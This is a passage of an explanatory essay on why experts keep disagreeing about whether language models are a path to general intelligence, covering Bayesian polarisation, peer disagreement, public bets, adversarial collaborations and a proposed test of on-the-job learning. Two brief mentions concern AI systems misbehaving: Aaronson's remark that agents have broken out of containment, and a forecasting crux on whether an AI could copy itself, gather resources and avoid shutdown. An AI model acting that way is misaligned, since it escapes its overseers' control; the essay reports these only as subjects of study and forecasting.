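Companies still have reasons to talk about AGI. In January 2025, at Donald Trump's press conference announcing the Stargate data centre project, the investor Masayoshi Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that such promises attract private and public money because nobody can say exactly what is being promised. They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said people should not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also think promises of AGI helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had passed. They advise asking which social or political problems a speaker who invokes AGI wants to cover up.

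Hanna and Bender are right that a vague promise is hard to hold anyone to. But vagueness doesn't always help those who make the promise, as Microsoft and OpenAI found when they had to write such a promise into a contract. It can also help sceptics, who can reject any system if they never specify what would qualify. The political effects vary too, since people who believe very powerful AI is close often want stricter regulation.

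Sceptics have interests of their own. Yann LeCun's company needs investors to believe that language models are a detour. Marcus has built much of his public reputation by criticising them. Hanna and Bender recommend their own book at the end of their essay. Collins told Physics Today in 2015 that computers were bad at handling speech because they "are not proper members of societies". Computers have since become very good at conversation, so he now has an earlier position to defend. University researchers also have a stake. The AAAI report describes research moving to companies that can afford the hardware, and a professor whose field has lost students and money to language models has some reason to hope they fail.

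### Does a motive show who is right?

These interests help explain why the argument continues, but they don't show which side is right. Aguilera Briones writes that a definition from someone who profits by it "is not thereby false", though it makes a poor public standard. In the perceptron dispute, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wanted to keep research money away from neural networks. They had that same motive both for their theorems, which were correct, and for their mistaken guess that networks with more layers would prove sterile.

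People's interests don't reliably predict what they will say about AGI. Huang was selling chips both when he dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone and when he announced its arrival. Huxiu's article notes that three OpenAI executives gave three different answers within ten days. Sam Altman said the company was not quite there but would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it had come 80% of the way, and then Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era.

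A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. OpenAI's financial interest is a good reason to be careful about its account of how it trained a model, but not a reason to doubt a proof by that model that anyone can check in Lean. Steven Shapin found that what scientists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh saw in the brain tended to match their position in local politics. Collins and Evans use his study to make a related distinction: this doesn't mean the scientists should have consulted the city's politicians about anatomy. Likewise, money influences what people say about AGI, but that doesn't make a company's share price evidence for or against it.

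People also had interests in the three scientific disputes. Weber had a grant to protect, the University of Utah hoped to profit from patents on cold fusion, and many geologists at Lamont were committed to the view that continents do not move. Those disputes ended anyway, largely because the decisive measurements did not depend on anyone's good faith. Physicists elsewhere could look for neutrons with their own detectors, and two Lamont researchers published the magnetic profile that showed their colleagues were wrong. ARC Prize's hidden games provide some of this independence for AI, but the companies still control the training data and the strongest models. The AI dispute also involves far more money. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is worth about 30,000 times the $4.5 million that Utah spent on its cold fusion institute.

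## Can reasonable people see the same evidence and never agree?

Even people with no financial stake in AI disagree about whether language models are progress toward general intelligence. Some may be careless or proud, but two people can see the same results, reason about them without a mistake, and still reach very different conclusions.

### Two readers of the same result

Under Bayes' rule, how much a result should change someone's belief in a claim depends on the result's *likelihood ratio*, which is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. By this rule, ten earthquakes should have been enough to change a strong doubter's mind about continental drift. But two people can see the same result and disagree about its likelihood ratio.

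Suppose Ana and Ben both start at even odds that language models are on a path to general intelligence. A new model then succeeds at a hard test. Ana thinks the probability of this was 0.9 if the models are on such a path and 0.3 if they aren't. Ben agrees about the 0.9, but thinks the probability was 0.85 even if they aren't, because the training data could explain the success. So one success multiplies Ana's odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, but Ben's by only 0.9 ÷ 0.85 = 1.06.

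| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a success | 3 | 1.06 |
| Belief after one success | 75% | 51% |
| Belief after ten independent successes | 99.998% | 64% |
| Successes needed to reach 99% | 5 | 81 |

Successes move Ana and Ben in the same direction at very different speeds, but a mix of successes and failures can move them in opposite directions. Ana gives a failure a probability of 0.1 if the models are on the path to general intelligence and 0.7 if they aren't, so one failure divides her odds by seven, and two successes more than make up for it. Ben's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.15, so a failure cuts his odds by only a third, but he needs eight successes to make up for it. If models pass eight tests out of ten, Ana ends up 99% confident that they are on the path, while Ben's confidence falls to 41%.

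In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart prove that shared evidence pushes two people's beliefs apart in opposite directions exactly when they read it differently in a particular way. The person who found the claim less likely (or equally likely) to begin with must think the evidence is more probable if the claim is false, and the other must think it is more probable if the claim is true. In one of their examples, two reasonable election experts learn who won each party's primary. One believes the first party has picked its weaker candidate, and lowers their estimate of its chances from 42% to 33%. The other believes it has picked its stronger candidate, and raises their estimate from 58% to 67%.

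Ben still has to defend his 0.85. It is plausible for an old public exam with answers online, but far too high for a machine-checked proof of a problem that had been open for more than forty years. He also must have held that estimate before seeing the result. Anyone who agreed with Yann LeCun in 2022 that text could never teach a model what happens to an object on a moving table can't say, after a model succeeds, that success was likely all along.

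Ana likewise has to count failures against her view. If she dismisses every failure because the next model will probably pass, she is treating failure as about equally likely whether or not her view is right. Success must then also be about equally likely either way, so it gives her view almost no support.

### Ten results may be worth two

The table assumes that the results are independent, meaning that once we know whether the models are on the path, one success doesn't make the next any more or less likely. Benchmark results don't fit this assumption. Epoch AI found median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks within and across subject categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component underlying most scores. A much smaller component might be noise, but it seems to distinguish models that are good at acting as agents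 but worse at vision and mathematics.

A model that has done well on nine such tests will probably do well on the tenth, so the tenth score adds little evidence. Suppose Ana thinks that, after one success, each further success has a probability of 0.95 if the models are on the path and 0.8 if they aren't. Her likelihood ratio for each later success drops from 3 to about 1.19, and ten successes take her to 93% instead of near certainty. If Ben's figures are 0.95 and 0.94, he gets to only 54%, close to where he started.

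Ana could answer that general ability would show up as a common factor behind the scores. That's a fair point, but she should count the common factor as one piece of evidence, however many benchmarks show it. Similarly, the 372 mathematical problems on which OpenAI reported solutions or progress in October amount to far fewer than 372 independent results, because one model produced all of that work.

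### When opinions merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a famous theorem that gives a reason to expect Ana and Ben to agree eventually. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) summarises it as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

Let *P*ₙ and *Q*ₙ be two people's probabilities after *n* pieces of evidence. The distance between them is their largest disagreement about any event *A*:

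d(*P*ₙ, *Q*ₙ) = the largest value of |*P*ₙ(*A*) − *Q*ₙ(*A*)|.

It is 0 if they agree about everything and 1 if they disagree as much as possible. Nielsen and Stewart's version of the theorem has three conditions:

1. Both people update by Bayes' rule on the same evidence.
2. The evidence keeps growing until it settles every question they have opinions about.
3. Anything that *Q* gives a probability of zero, *P* also gives a probability of zero.

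Then *P* must assign probability 1 to the distance shrinking to zero. If the third condition also holds with the two people swapped, both expect to agree eventually.

Agreement can take a long time even in an easy case. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, although strictly a related theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias. A sceptic initially expects heads on 11% of tosses and an optimist on 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but the distance between their opinions about the coin has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. That distance shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reaching 0.05 would take about 14,000. Nobody will have that many independent results about whether language models are on the way to general intelligence.

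The conditions are also hard to meet. A person who gives machine understanding a probability of zero will never change their mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires the third condition, even though such a person looks dogmatic. When the possibilities form a continuum, everyone has to give some of them zero, and no general principle determines which ones. They prove that under a weaker condition, a rational person must be certain only that they and the other person will either come to agree or polarise.

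The AI dispute fails the first condition because companies keep their training data and strongest models private. It may also fail the second, if no possible observation would settle whether a system understands what it writes.

People can also move apart because they hold opinions on several issues at once. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that evidence about how issues are correlated can polarise people who all reason correctly. Suppose Ana and Ben consider two claims, that benchmark scores reflect real ability and that models will soon do most office work, and both treat them as unrelated. Ana gives each claim a 70% chance and Ben gives each 30%. A study then convinces them that the claims are either both true or both false. Ana's confidence in each claim rises to 84% and Ben's falls to 16%, although the study didn't test whether either claim is true.

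### What if nobody is sure how to read the results?

The coin example works because both people know what heads means. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies what happens when people are slightly unsure how to interpret a signal.

In the usual model, each person knows how often a signal should appear if a claim is true and how often if it is false. With enough data, they learn the actual frequency and can tell whether the claim is true. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, each person thinks any frequency is possible whether the claim is true or false, even if some are extremely unlikely. People still learn the actual frequency, but their conclusions depend on how probable each of them thought that frequency was if the claim was true, compared with if it was false.

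Suppose models pass 95% of thousands of tests. Ana thinks a rate that high is four times as likely if the models are progress toward general intelligence as if they are not. Ben thinks it is half as likely, because he would expect real progress to produce more uneven results and suspects that only leaked answers produce such consistent ones. If both start at even odds, Ana ends up 80% confident that the models are progress, and Ben 33%. More tests with the same pass rate won't change either figure. Ana and Ben will make the same forecasts about the next thousand tests but still disagree about whether the results are evidence of progress.

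Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a doubt about how to read the signal, however small, can take a form that makes two people nearly certain they will end up disagreeing significantly, even while each is nearly certain of learning the truth. Disagreement can survive if the probability they give to surprising frequencies falls slowly as those frequencies become more extreme, but it vanishes if the probability falls as fast as in the tails of a bell curve. Opinions can even converge for a long time and then separate again, once there is enough data for fine differences in interpretation to matter.

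Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there would be a good reason to promote a candidate, and five would be a better one. But if a candidate had 2,000, the president would doubt what she'd heard about the journal. The sudden jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores raises the same doubt. Some people see it as a huge gain in ability, while others think the test has stopped measuring what it was meant to.

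The theorem is less discouraging in practice, because it assumes people learn only from the signals, while researchers can also examine the instrument. They can search for leaked questions, write fresh ones or change the harness, and each check narrows the range of reasonable interpretations. Physicists tested Joseph Weber's bars in a similar way, by feeding in pulses of known energy. Without such checks, collecting more scores may do very little to bring Ana and Ben closer to agreement.

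### Should Ana listen to Ben?

Ben's disagreement gives Ana one more piece of evidence. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over how much disagreement should matter when it comes from an *epistemic peer*, someone equally well placed to judge the question.

In David Christensen's standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither should stay confident, since one of them has made a mistake and they can't tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) calls the general principle the Equal Weight View. A person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own, and can't dismiss it merely because the two conflict.

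Thomas Kelly objected in 2005 that Ben's opinion isn't new evidence if he formed it from results Ana has already seen, so she would be counting those results twice. Correlated benchmarks lead to the same double counting. But Ana may have misread the results, and Ben's disagreement is some evidence that she did.

Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) ask in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* whether scientists should behave like the friends at the restaurant. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the epidemiologists Johan Giesecke and Neil Ferguson disagreed publicly about how deadly the virus was and whether strict measures would save many lives in the long run. Cocchiaro and Trpin argue that scientists can be peers even if they use different methods, and so face pressure to compromise. Two conflicting opinions can't both be accurate, even if both are reasonable given the evidence.

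Scientists also have a good reason to hold out. Historical cases and computer models suggest that a community can settle on a false theory if everyone agrees too soon, and stubborn members help keep alternatives alive. Cocchiaro and Trpin don't claim to solve the puzzle, but they think holding out is more reasonable when new evidence is coming and the two sides are exploring different approaches, and compromise is more reasonable when the disagreement is about a simple fact. They also warn against just counting how many people hold each view, because a majority whose members share a background carries less weight than one whose members reached their opinions independently.

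By these standards LeCun has good reason to keep building his alternative to language models, since evidence arrives constantly and few others are trying his approach. But that justifies his work more than his confidence. Copernicus could pursue the sun-centred system before anyone had shown it was right, and LeCun could put the chance that language models are a dead end at 60% and still work full-time on his alternative. Separating what people work on from how confident they are seems to remove a good part of the puzzle, although people may find it hard to raise money for a project while admitting it has a 40% chance of being unnecessary.

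The philosopher Richard Feldman holds that peers who have shared all their evidence and still disagree should suspend judgment. In *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves*, Ben Almassi uses Weber's case to reply that full disclosure is hard to achieve in experimental physics. Weber knew his own equipment and data in a way his critics didn't, and they had their own reasons to distrust him, so Almassi thinks both sides could be reasonable.

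That defence of Weber works better for 1970 than for 1975, because by 1975 his critics had analysed one of his tapes and found the programming error. Unequal access to evidence excuses a disagreement only while the access remains unequal. In AI, access is still very unequal. An OpenAI researcher who has spent months with an unreleased model and a professor who has read the announcement could both be reasonable and still disagree widely. The company could narrow their disagreement by giving outsiders access.

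### Which parts can evidence settle?

None of this makes the dispute unresolvable in principle, but it contains at least five questions, and evidence bears on them very differently.

| Part of the dispute | An example | Can evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the models can do | Is there anything trivial that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra can't? | Yes, for a given model and set-up |
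| How they do it | Did a model recall a proof or work it out? | Largely, with access to the model and its training data |
| What further development will bring | Will a language model ever run a household robot reliably? | Yes if one does. If none has yet, only a forecast with a date can fail |
| What deserves the name | Can a system that forms no lasting memories be generally intelligent? | No, though it can show which definitions are useful |
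| What people should value | Does learning from a few examples matter more than doing useful work? | No, though it can show what follows from either choice |

It is hardest to say whether evidence could settle the question of how models work. Tim Maudlin's worry about the look-up table is partly factual, since researchers can find out whether a model stores answers or computes them. But someone could accept a complete account of the computation and still ask whether it involves any understanding. That question might never be settled, unless they are just using the word "understanding" differently from others.

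A language model that met an agreed standard of general intelligence would refute the claim that language models are a dead end, but no number of disappointing years could refute the claim that they will eventually meet it. If the system that succeeded combined a language model with something like LeCun's world models, people could still disagree about how much credit the language model deserved.

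People also switch between these questions without noticing. When Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, that settled a question about what models can do, and much of the argument then shifted to whether such games have anything to do with intelligence. Because the argument continued, an onlooker might miss that the question had changed and conclude that evidence never settles anything here.

Disagreements about value and naming can still end in a bargain or a vote, and sometimes people have to act before they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a doctor who suspends judgment about whether surgery or medication is better still has to decide what to do, because waiting is also a choice. A government deciding how to regulate language models is in the same position.

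### The models keep changing

In Weber's dispute, and in those over cold fusion and continental drift, the thing under study did not change during the argument. The physicists who detected a gravitational wave in 2015 were looking for the same kind of wave that Weber had announced in 1969. Palladium behaves as it did in 1989, and the continents still move a few centimetres a year. Language models, by contrast, can be replaced within months, as when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and a successor in November.

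If somebody replaced QuantEcon's coin after every 20 tosses, and the old coin were no guide to the new one, the sceptic and the optimist would still differ by 24 percentage points about the next toss when they had to start again. The problem isn't quite so bad with language models, because each resembles the last, but some evidence does go out of date. Harry Collins and Simon Thorne tested their apocalypse puzzle on the models of April 2025, and their results are weak evidence of what a model can do now. A critic's claim can be true when written but false by the time it's published, and readers may mistake this for a refutation of the critic's whole view.

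Because new models replace old ones, proponents can also say that the next model will fix any given failure, and they have often been right. Believers in cold fusion didn't have this excuse when a cell produced no heat, because they couldn't promise a better version of palladium. The reply is fair if the proponent specifies which failure will be fixed and by when.

The tests also change. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks on one scale to help measure progress after individual benchmarks are no longer useful. If some models have taken both of two benchmarks, Epoch can estimate how much harder one is than the other, and so compare an old model with a new one that never took the same test. But this assumes that a single scale fits all the models reasonably well, and the index ranks them only against each other.

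Rapid change also has an advantage, because a forecast about language models may be proved right or wrong within a year. Geologists waited half a century for the measurements that vindicated Alfred Wegener. Claims about the whole class of models also stay useful much longer than claims about a single model. Toby Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old concerns a model that OpenAI has already superseded, while LeCun's claim about the table covered every model trained only on text.

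## What would settle the dispute?

Evidence can answer some of the questions in this dispute, and a few people have tried to agree in advance on which evidence would count. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026) explains why that is worth doing. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic is when AI agents break out of containment and AI solves major mathematical problems. Both have now happened. He is tired of people who respond by naming something AI hasn't done yet and promising to reconsider when it does. A written agreement can't force people to change their minds, but it makes it obvious when they break a promise to do so.

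### The bet that ends in 2027

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms of a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Someone who took Brundage's side purely for money would need a 91% chance of winning to break even. But both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities.

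Forecasters thought Brundage had made a poor bet. In January 2025 Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on a public forecasting site, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasters. Here is how the tasks stood in late 2026:

| Task | State in late 2026 | What people could argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | No agreed result | Whether a model knows "when to laugh" |
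| Answer questions about new novels | No agreed result | "Reliably" |
| Write obituaries as good as the New York Times', with no invented facts | No agreed result | How many obituaries to check |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Partly done: GPT-6 Astra learned the small games in ARC-AGI-3 | "Almost any" |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No agreed result | "Persuasive" |
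| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | No agreed result | "Bug-free", and how much existing code a model may reuse |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | No known success | "Calibre" |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No known success | "Calibre" |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | AI has solved famous problems in mathematics | Whether mathematics counts, and how much people helped |
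| Turn arbitrary written proofs into a form a computer can check | Done for some extremely long proofs | Which proofs to test |

The day before OpenAI released Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. After the release, he repeated that no AI had succeeded at any of them, as far as he knew. AI now appears to have done the last one. In October the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the agents took 24 days.

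Even so, the last task isn't fully specified. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, Marcus and Brundage specified a test that requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are already in a computer-readable library, or that a system can trace back to results in the library by reading a limited number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage left that number "TBA".

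The three tasks that mention prizes will probably decide the bet. Brundage would lose even if a system did all of the other seven, which include following any film, learning almost any game and writing flawless software. He therefore needs a system to do at least one of the three, and two of them depend on literary taste.

The third, a Nobel-calibre discovery, is the most likely to cause an argument. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and a computer verified the proof. Judges could reasonably accept a result this impressive. They could also reasonably reject it, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize and the bet requires a *scientific* discovery with "little or no human involvement". VentureBeat reports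 that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

Marcus and Brundage gave their judges broad discretion. The judges must decide whether a system could have done each task by the deadline with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if they never saw it do so. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether a company chose to have an AI write a screenplay, but the judges may have to rule on tasks that no system has attempted. They can allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems, so they may also have to decide how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the AI.

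The AGI Society lists these ten tasks and the Turing test among proposed tests of general intelligence, so the result may matter to people outside the bet. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but the terms include no interpretation of seven.

### How other bets have ended

In March 2025, Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu $750 against $250 that no AI would independently write a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* by 2030. Litt himself would judge the quality. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026. No AI had yet met the condition, but OpenAI had just announced ten new results, and Litt expected a qualifying paper very soon.

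The bet went about as well as a bet can. The claim was narrow, the sceptic was the judge, and when he lost he publicly changed his mind about how fast AI was improving. But Litt also told Be Giant that success showed less than he had expected. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and he now says that is "definitely not true". The models still lack many of the skills mathematicians use, and make up for this by being superhuman in other ways.

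A vaguer bet, between the political scientist Charles Murray and the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, went worse. In 2018 Murray predicted that most of the genetic picture of intelligence would be filled in by 2025, and he promised to sit through a lecture called "Who Was More Right?" that autumn. Turkheimer (2026), in *Charles Murray Replies About Our Bet*, says that he claimed victory in a magazine article and that Murray promised a reply in early 2026, which never came. Murray has since discussed the bet briefly on a podcast. They had not agreed on how much of the picture counted as "most" or on who would decide.

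### The medal that nobody awards

A forecasting site can collect predictions from thousands of people, but someone still has to decide what happened. One of the best-known questions on Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. A single system has to meet four criteria:

- pass a Turing test hard enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences
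- do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, with limited practice.

The organisers no longer run the Loebner Prize. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this criterion is still the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which a person tries to make the machine fail. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), closed as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's short test with laypeople doesn't clearly help settle whether the criterion has been met.

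Forecasters on Metaculus predict when the first weakly general AI will arrive. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by majority vote (Metaculus, 2023). In July 2026, the roughly 1,800 forecasters expected the first such system in September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. That range must reflect uncertainty about both AI and how the three judges would vote.

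Victor Li set up a simpler version, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, on the prediction market Manifold. It would pay out if "industry experts" agreed that this had happened, and Li would decide the outcome himself. One trader objected that this was like asking a car salesman how good the car is. Li told another that he basically expected the technology to qualify, but was betting on "no" because he doubted that the experts would admit it. Under such rules, the market price is largely a forecast of what the judges will say.

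### Experiments that opponents design together

Bettors agree on what to look for, but they usually wait for the evidence to appear. In an *adversarial collaboration*, a method promoted by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, opponents try to design an experiment for which their views predict different results. Before collecting data, they write down what each expects and how they will interpret each outcome. A neutral party often runs the experiment or settles disagreements.

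In an early case that ended well, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached different findings on whether people work harder for goals they help to set. In 1988 they published four joint experiments, with Edwin Locke as a neutral third party. Much of the conflict came from the instructions, because Latham had explained the reasons for the goals he assigned, while Erez had stated hers curtly. They had been running different experiments without realising it, much as OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation had been testing the same model with different memory settings.

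The Cogitate Consortium tried the method on a much deeper disagreement, about how the brain produces conscious experience. *Integrated information theory* holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions with the consortium, and laboratories committed to neither theory collected the data.

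The consortium showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity in three ways. The first theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. The second predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.

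*Nature* published the results in April 2025. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture did, but the sustained synchrony was missing. The front of the brain carried information about what kind of picture people saw, but little about some of its details, and the second burst was mostly absent. The consortium concluded that the results challenged central claims of both theories.

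Neither side gave up its theory. The consortium had presented early results in June 2023, and that September 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory and argued that the experiment had not tested its core claims. This dispute was still going on in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. The collaboration had settled several predictions, but not whether they followed from the theory's core claims, and the letter's signatories had never agreed to the collaboration's terms.

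At the same event in 2023, the neuroscientist Christof Koch conceded a bet to David Chalmers and gave him a case of wine. Koch had bet 25 years earlier that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness by then. The two then renewed the bet for another 25 years.

### Twenty-two people and one percentage point

The Forecasting Research Institute used adversarial collaboration for a dispute closer to the one over AGI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes how the institute brought together 22 people in 2023. Half were specialists worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records. The two groups read each other's arguments and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds.

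The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, so their disagreement was not mainly about whether such systems would exist.

One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. The groups agreed on many forecasts for the next few years, so few near-term events could test one view against the other. They differed more deeply about how quickly the world changes and who has the burden of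 proof. Sceptics wanted strong evidence for an extraordinary claim, while the worried group thought anyone building machines smarter than people ought to show that the machines were safe.

This result was still useful because it ruled out the hopeful theory that the two groups hadn't listened to each other. The groups also agreed more than expected about longer periods. The sceptics gave a median of 30%, and the worried group 40%, for the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

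The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who worked on the institute's study, had already written with Gregory Mitchell in 2009 that adversarial collaboration is most feasible when it is least needed, because it works best when opponents already accept the same methods. The dispute over AGI as a whole is therefore a poor candidate, but parts of it, such as whether a model can learn a job, are much more promising.

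### Letting outsiders in

Some disagreements persist because only one side can see the evidence. After OpenAI released its mathematics in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the model could be a real step toward AGI, or just a clever use of proof checkers and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He couldn't tell which because OpenAI had disclosed so little about its procedure, training and failures. Zvi Mowshowitz's count of the attempted problems partly answers the question about failures, but Marcus's other questions remain open.

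Two companies have since let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff much the same access as employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

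In its first major report from Anthropic, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. Readers therefore learn what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. That is better than having only the company's word, since METR doesn't sell models. But these reports still require trust, whereas readers can check a proof in Lean without trusting anyone.

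The evaluators are also there mainly to study safety and the pace of research, and nobody has asked them to decide whether a model is generally intelligent. But someone with employee-level access could confirm that a test was not in the training data, and that the company did not run it many times and report only the best result. Outsiders can't check either of these.

### A test that both sides could sign

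Richard Sutton says that language models don't keep learning from experience while in use. Many proponents think notes and other memory features now let the models do this well enough. The two views predict different results for a model that starts an unfamiliar job, so a sceptic and a proponent could both sign an agreement like this one. Its numbers are only a starting point for negotiation.

1. **Claim.** A named model can learn unfamiliar office work from experience about as efficiently as an adult can.
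2. **Task.** A neutral team invents ten office jobs, such as settling claims for an insurer with peculiar rules. Each job has 300 cases. After each case, the worker sees the correct decision but not the rule behind it.
3. **Harness.** The model uses the memory features that its developer sells to ordinary customers. Nobody may add instructions or code for a particular job. The team also publishes scores from a bare harness, as ARC Prize does, but these don't affect the outcome.
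4. **People.** Twenty adults with office experience, but none in that trade, do each job over ten half-days. They may take notes, and they earn more for accurate work. Those who never learn the job stay in the results.
5. **Data.** The team writes the jobs after the developer has finished training the model. An evaluator inside the company confirms that nobody there has seen them or altered the model. The team replaces any job that the model or most of the people can already do before receiving feedback.
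6. **Control.** In an extra run, the model gets feedback from an office with different rules. If it still learns the first office's rules, it must be getting them from somewhere else, and the job doesn't count.
7. **Judges.** Each side names one judge, and those two choose a third. They decide only whether everyone followed the agreement, and they do so before seeing the scores.

A worker has learned a job on first getting 27 of the last 30 cases right. If the median person needs *h* cases to get there and the model needs *m*, taking the median of five runs, the model's efficiency is

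*E* = *h* / *m*.

If people need 120 cases and the model needs 150, *E* is 0.8. A model that never learns the job scores zero. The model passes a job if *E* is at least 0.8, and the number of passes determines what each side concedes:

| Jobs passed | The sceptic concedes | The proponent concedes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | Language models can learn unfamiliar office work about as efficiently as people, so an inability to learn on the job is no longer a reason to call them a dead end | The result covers office work with quick feedback, and it doesn't prove AGI |
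| 3 to 7 | The model can learn some jobs this way | It can't do so dependably |
| 0 to 2 | A later language model might still succeed | This model lacks the ability, and the harness is not to blame. Any claim about a later model needs a date and ten new jobs |

The pass mark is below 1 because requiring *E* to be at least 1 would in effect demand a model that was better than people. A model exactly as efficient as the median person would have about an even chance of beating that person on each job, so it would win at least eight out of ten only about one time in eighteen. A model that can reach 0.8 on four-fifths of all jobs of this kind would pass eight or more about two-thirds of the time, and it would almost never end up in the bottom row.

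Both sides should also write down beforehand how likely they think each outcome is. If the proponent gives the top row 70% and the sceptic gives it 10%, an onlooker who trusted them equally should favour the proponent by seven to one after a success. If both say 60%, they have no reason to spend money on the test. The test would not be very expensive. Wages would come to $200,000 if 200 people each worked the equivalent of five full days at $200 a day.

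The control in the sixth clause checks for the kind of error that muddled clocks exposed by accident in Joseph Weber's work, when his analysis found a signal where there could not have been one. The judges have far less room to interpret than those in Marcus and Brundage's bet, because an answer key determines the scores. They resemble the LIGO physicists who analysed possible signals without knowing which ones their leaders had planted.

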